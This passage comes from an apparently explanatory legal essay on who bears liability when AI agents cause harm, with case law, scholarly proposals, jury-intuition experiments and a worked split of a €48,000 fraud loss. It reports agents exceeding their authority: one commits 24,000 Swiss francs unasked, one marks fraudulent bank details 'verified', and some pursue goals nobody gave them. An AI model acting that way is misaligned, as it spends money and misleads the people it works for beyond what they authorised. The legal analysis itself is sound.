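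The case began in 2023 but is still at an early stage, and as of 6 July 2026 no court had decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim, according to HR Dive. Workday argues that the federal age statute doesn't let job applicants sue over a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms older people. Lin allowed those claims and, on 6 July 2026, refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

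*Mobley* supports the view that a customer's involvement doesn't automatically relieve the vendor of responsibility. But the ruling rests on the word "agent" in particular statutes, and Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. If the evidence shows that the employers' managers carefully reviewed every applicant, Workday's product will look more like the spreadsheet. The case also can't show how to divide the cost, because the employers are not defendants.

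### Three proposals for dividing responsibility

The "just and equitable" standard gives a judge little guidance on how to divide responsibility when an agent took 200 steps. Scholars and policy researchers have proposed more structured approaches based on the type of interaction, a graph of causes, and the agent's level of autonomy.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm, using the agent's log:

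- In tool use, the person controls each step, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In collaborative planning, the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. Responsibility depends on who controlled the harmful step and what they could have known.
- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the person's goal with one that nobody gave it. The developer is strictly liable.

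In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Yao treats this as collaborative planning, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set. A general request for access to an event doesn't authorise a five-figure payment, so the developer or operator may be liable if nothing limited the agent's spending or made it ask first. The user's share of responsibility grows if he knowingly let the agent sign contracts without restriction.

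The payments to the fraudster would also count as collaborative planning, since the agent was trying to pay an invoice. Yao would require a confirmation before any irreversible payment. The clerk confirmed the payment, but the screen didn't show the new bank account, so most of the responsibility would probably fall on the developer. An unauthorised loan taken out to pay the invoice would be in the same category, because borrowing still served the owner's goal.

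Yao's weakest point is the comparison with independent contractors. Someone who hires a builder is generally not liable for the builder's careless methods, but the builder is. An AI agent can't be liable, so Yao puts the developer in its place. Yet the developer may know nothing about the user or the task, and in some ways is more like the company that made the builder's tools than the builder. The method also depends on logs that the likely defendants control. Yao sensibly proposes that courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them.

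*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. The agent's pursuit of goals serves as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care people took. The paper then places this evidence on a graph that links the developer, the operator, the user and any other agents to the harm. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user's request was innocent and none of the agents can be sued, so the graph is meant to trace the copying back to human choices.

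For the invoice firm, a graph would clearly show how one person's choice shaped another's. An arrow from the developer's decision to hide new bank accounts to the clerk's approval would show that the approval resulted partly from the design. But the arrow would not show what percentage of the loss each person should bear, so two judges could draw the same graph and still divide the loss differently, one 80/20 and the other 50/50. The proxy for foresight is also doubtful, since an agent may predict something that never occurred to its developer.

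Interface would divide responsibility by the agent's level of autonomy. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift towards developers at level 3 of 5, but in the main text it stays with users up to level 3. An agent that chooses whom to pay but waits for a clerk's approval is plausibly near that boundary, so the proposal gives no clear answer in the invoice case. Interface also admits that users might deploy the most autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability, and sensibly concludes that neither users nor developers should be fully free of responsibility. This means the level of autonomy can't settle how responsibility is divided between them.

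Yao's method is the most useful of these to a judge because it examines one harmful step at a time. Mukherjee and Chang's graph could help organise the evidence about that step. The judge would still have to decide how much blame each person deserves.

### How people divide responsibility between humans and AI

Juries and judges also bring their own intuitions about causes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested such intuitions in five online experiments with British and American participants. The first experiment had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have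 foreseen the losses.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. These were the average scores for causing the losses:

| Story | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Participants gave the user a much higher score for choosing the harmful method than for setting only an innocent goal. When the AI chose the method, it made little difference whether it had also chosen the goal. In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack. Participants gave the person a score above 90 for that choice, compared with about 80 for the AI when it had made the same choice.

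The fourth experiment added a developer that had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the outcome as the AI, and they rated the user lower than people had when the story mentioned no developer. The fifth described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI chose to hack, the user's score fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing.

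That last result should interest lawyers because it suggests that merely describing an agent in more detail can make its user look less responsible. But the scores did not have to add up to 100, so they are not shares of liability. Participants also read only a few lines about a crime that involved no approval step, while jurors hear days of evidence and discuss it. Participants could blame the AI, which a court can't order to pay. The experiments don't show where people would assign those 80 points if they could not blame the AI, as may be the case for a California jury under AB 316.

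### Would strict liability make the touchpoints irrelevant?

Strict liability would make each person's actions less important, because the claimant would not have to prove that the defendant was careless. The claimant would still have to prove that the agent, or a defect in it, caused the harm, and what each person did is part of that evidence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, the most developed example, treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link in some cases, for instance when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant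 shows that it is likely.

The directive also covers mistakes by people other than the developer. Suppose a defective agent deletes someone's family photographs after a repair technician carelessly approves the deletion. The technician's mistake doesn't reduce the developer's liability for the cost of recovering the photographs. If the owner carelessly approved the deletion instead, a court could reduce the compensation or refuse it.

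None of this would help the invoice firm. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for business and data used for professional purposes. A company that loses €48,000 to a fraudster still needs a claim in contract or negligence.

In the United States, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, neither of which is law, would also require plaintiffs to prove causation but not fault. Unless such a statute has its own rule on intervening acts, a defendant could still argue that a person's deliberate choice broke the chain of causation. The tests for that would then matter as much as they do now, and the dispute between *Empress* and *Kennedy* suggests that judges might use a different test for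 strict liability than for negligence.

There are serious arguments against strict liability:

- It could discourage useful products, especially from small companies. Interface reports this concern but says conclusive evidence is limited, and notes that liability might also encourage research on safety.
- A developer can't see how every customer configures an agent. If it has to pay for the consequences of careless settings, careful customers will pay for them too through higher prices.
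- An operator who expects the developer to pay has less reason to set limits or train its staff.
- It may remove less than it promises. To decide whether an agent's design was defective, a court may have to ask whether a safer design was reasonable, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

The best argument for strict liability is that it is hard to justify making victims prove which of several companies was careless when they had no part in running the agent and can't see its logs. Yao accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when no record of the interaction exists. Interface would consider it mainly for the most autonomous agents, where people have the fewest chances to step in. Starting with those agents seems better than imposing strict liability on every invoice tool, particularly if the law still reduces damages for victims who were themselves careless.

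### Dividing the €48,000

Suppose the money belonged to the firm, which sues the developer in England. Their contract required the developer to take reasonable care. The percentages below are illustrative, and a judge could reasonably choose different ones.

The agent accepted a fraudster's bank details from an email and marked them "details verified". The screen didn't show that the account was new. The administrator hadn't set up a list of approved accounts. The clerk approved the batch in four seconds. All five payments left within two seconds, so the manager had no chance to stop them.

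The developer should bear 65%, or €31,200, because it created the weakness and hid the one fact that would have exposed the fraud. The firm would bear the other €16,800, mostly because the list of approved accounts was missing. The clerk's haste counts for less, because reading the screen carefully would probably not have revealed the problem. The owner's decision to start the agent adds nothing to the firm's share, since a careful owner could have made the same decision.

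**A clear warning.** Now suppose the screen showed the new account in red, with an instruction to call the supplier on a number from the firm's records. The clerk had been trained to do this and had all afternoon, but approved the payments without calling. The agent sent one payment an hour. After the first, the log showed a warning from the bank that the account name didn't match the supplier's, and the manager dismissed it without investigating.

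The developer should bear a much smaller share, but not zero, because it could have made the agent hold the money until someone recorded the call, and it knew or should have known that people miss warnings. The manager couldn't have stopped the first payment, so a careful court might divide responsibility for that payment separately from the other four.

| Whose conduct | Hidden account: all five payments | Clear warning: first payment | Clear warning: other four payments |
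|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 65% (€31,200) | 25% (€2,400) | 15% (€5,760) |
| Administrator | 25% (€12,000) | 15% (€1,440) | 10% (€3,840) |
| Clerk | 10% (€4,800) | 60% (€5,760) | 40% (€15,360) |
| Manager | 0% | 0% | 35% (€13,440) |
| Owner | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the clear warning, the firm would recover €8,160 and bear €39,840 itself. The court would add together the shares of the firm's own people, so the clerk's share of €21,120 doesn't mean that the clerk has to pay that amount.

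The wording of the contract could change both results. English courts generally don't reduce damages for contributory negligence when the defendant broke an absolute promise rather than a promise to take care. If the developer had promised that the agent would never pay an unverified account, the firm might recover the full €48,000 even though the clerk ignored the red warning, unless the clerk's conduct broke the chain of causation. If the contract validly capped the developer's liability at €5,000, the firm would recover €5,000 on either set of facts.
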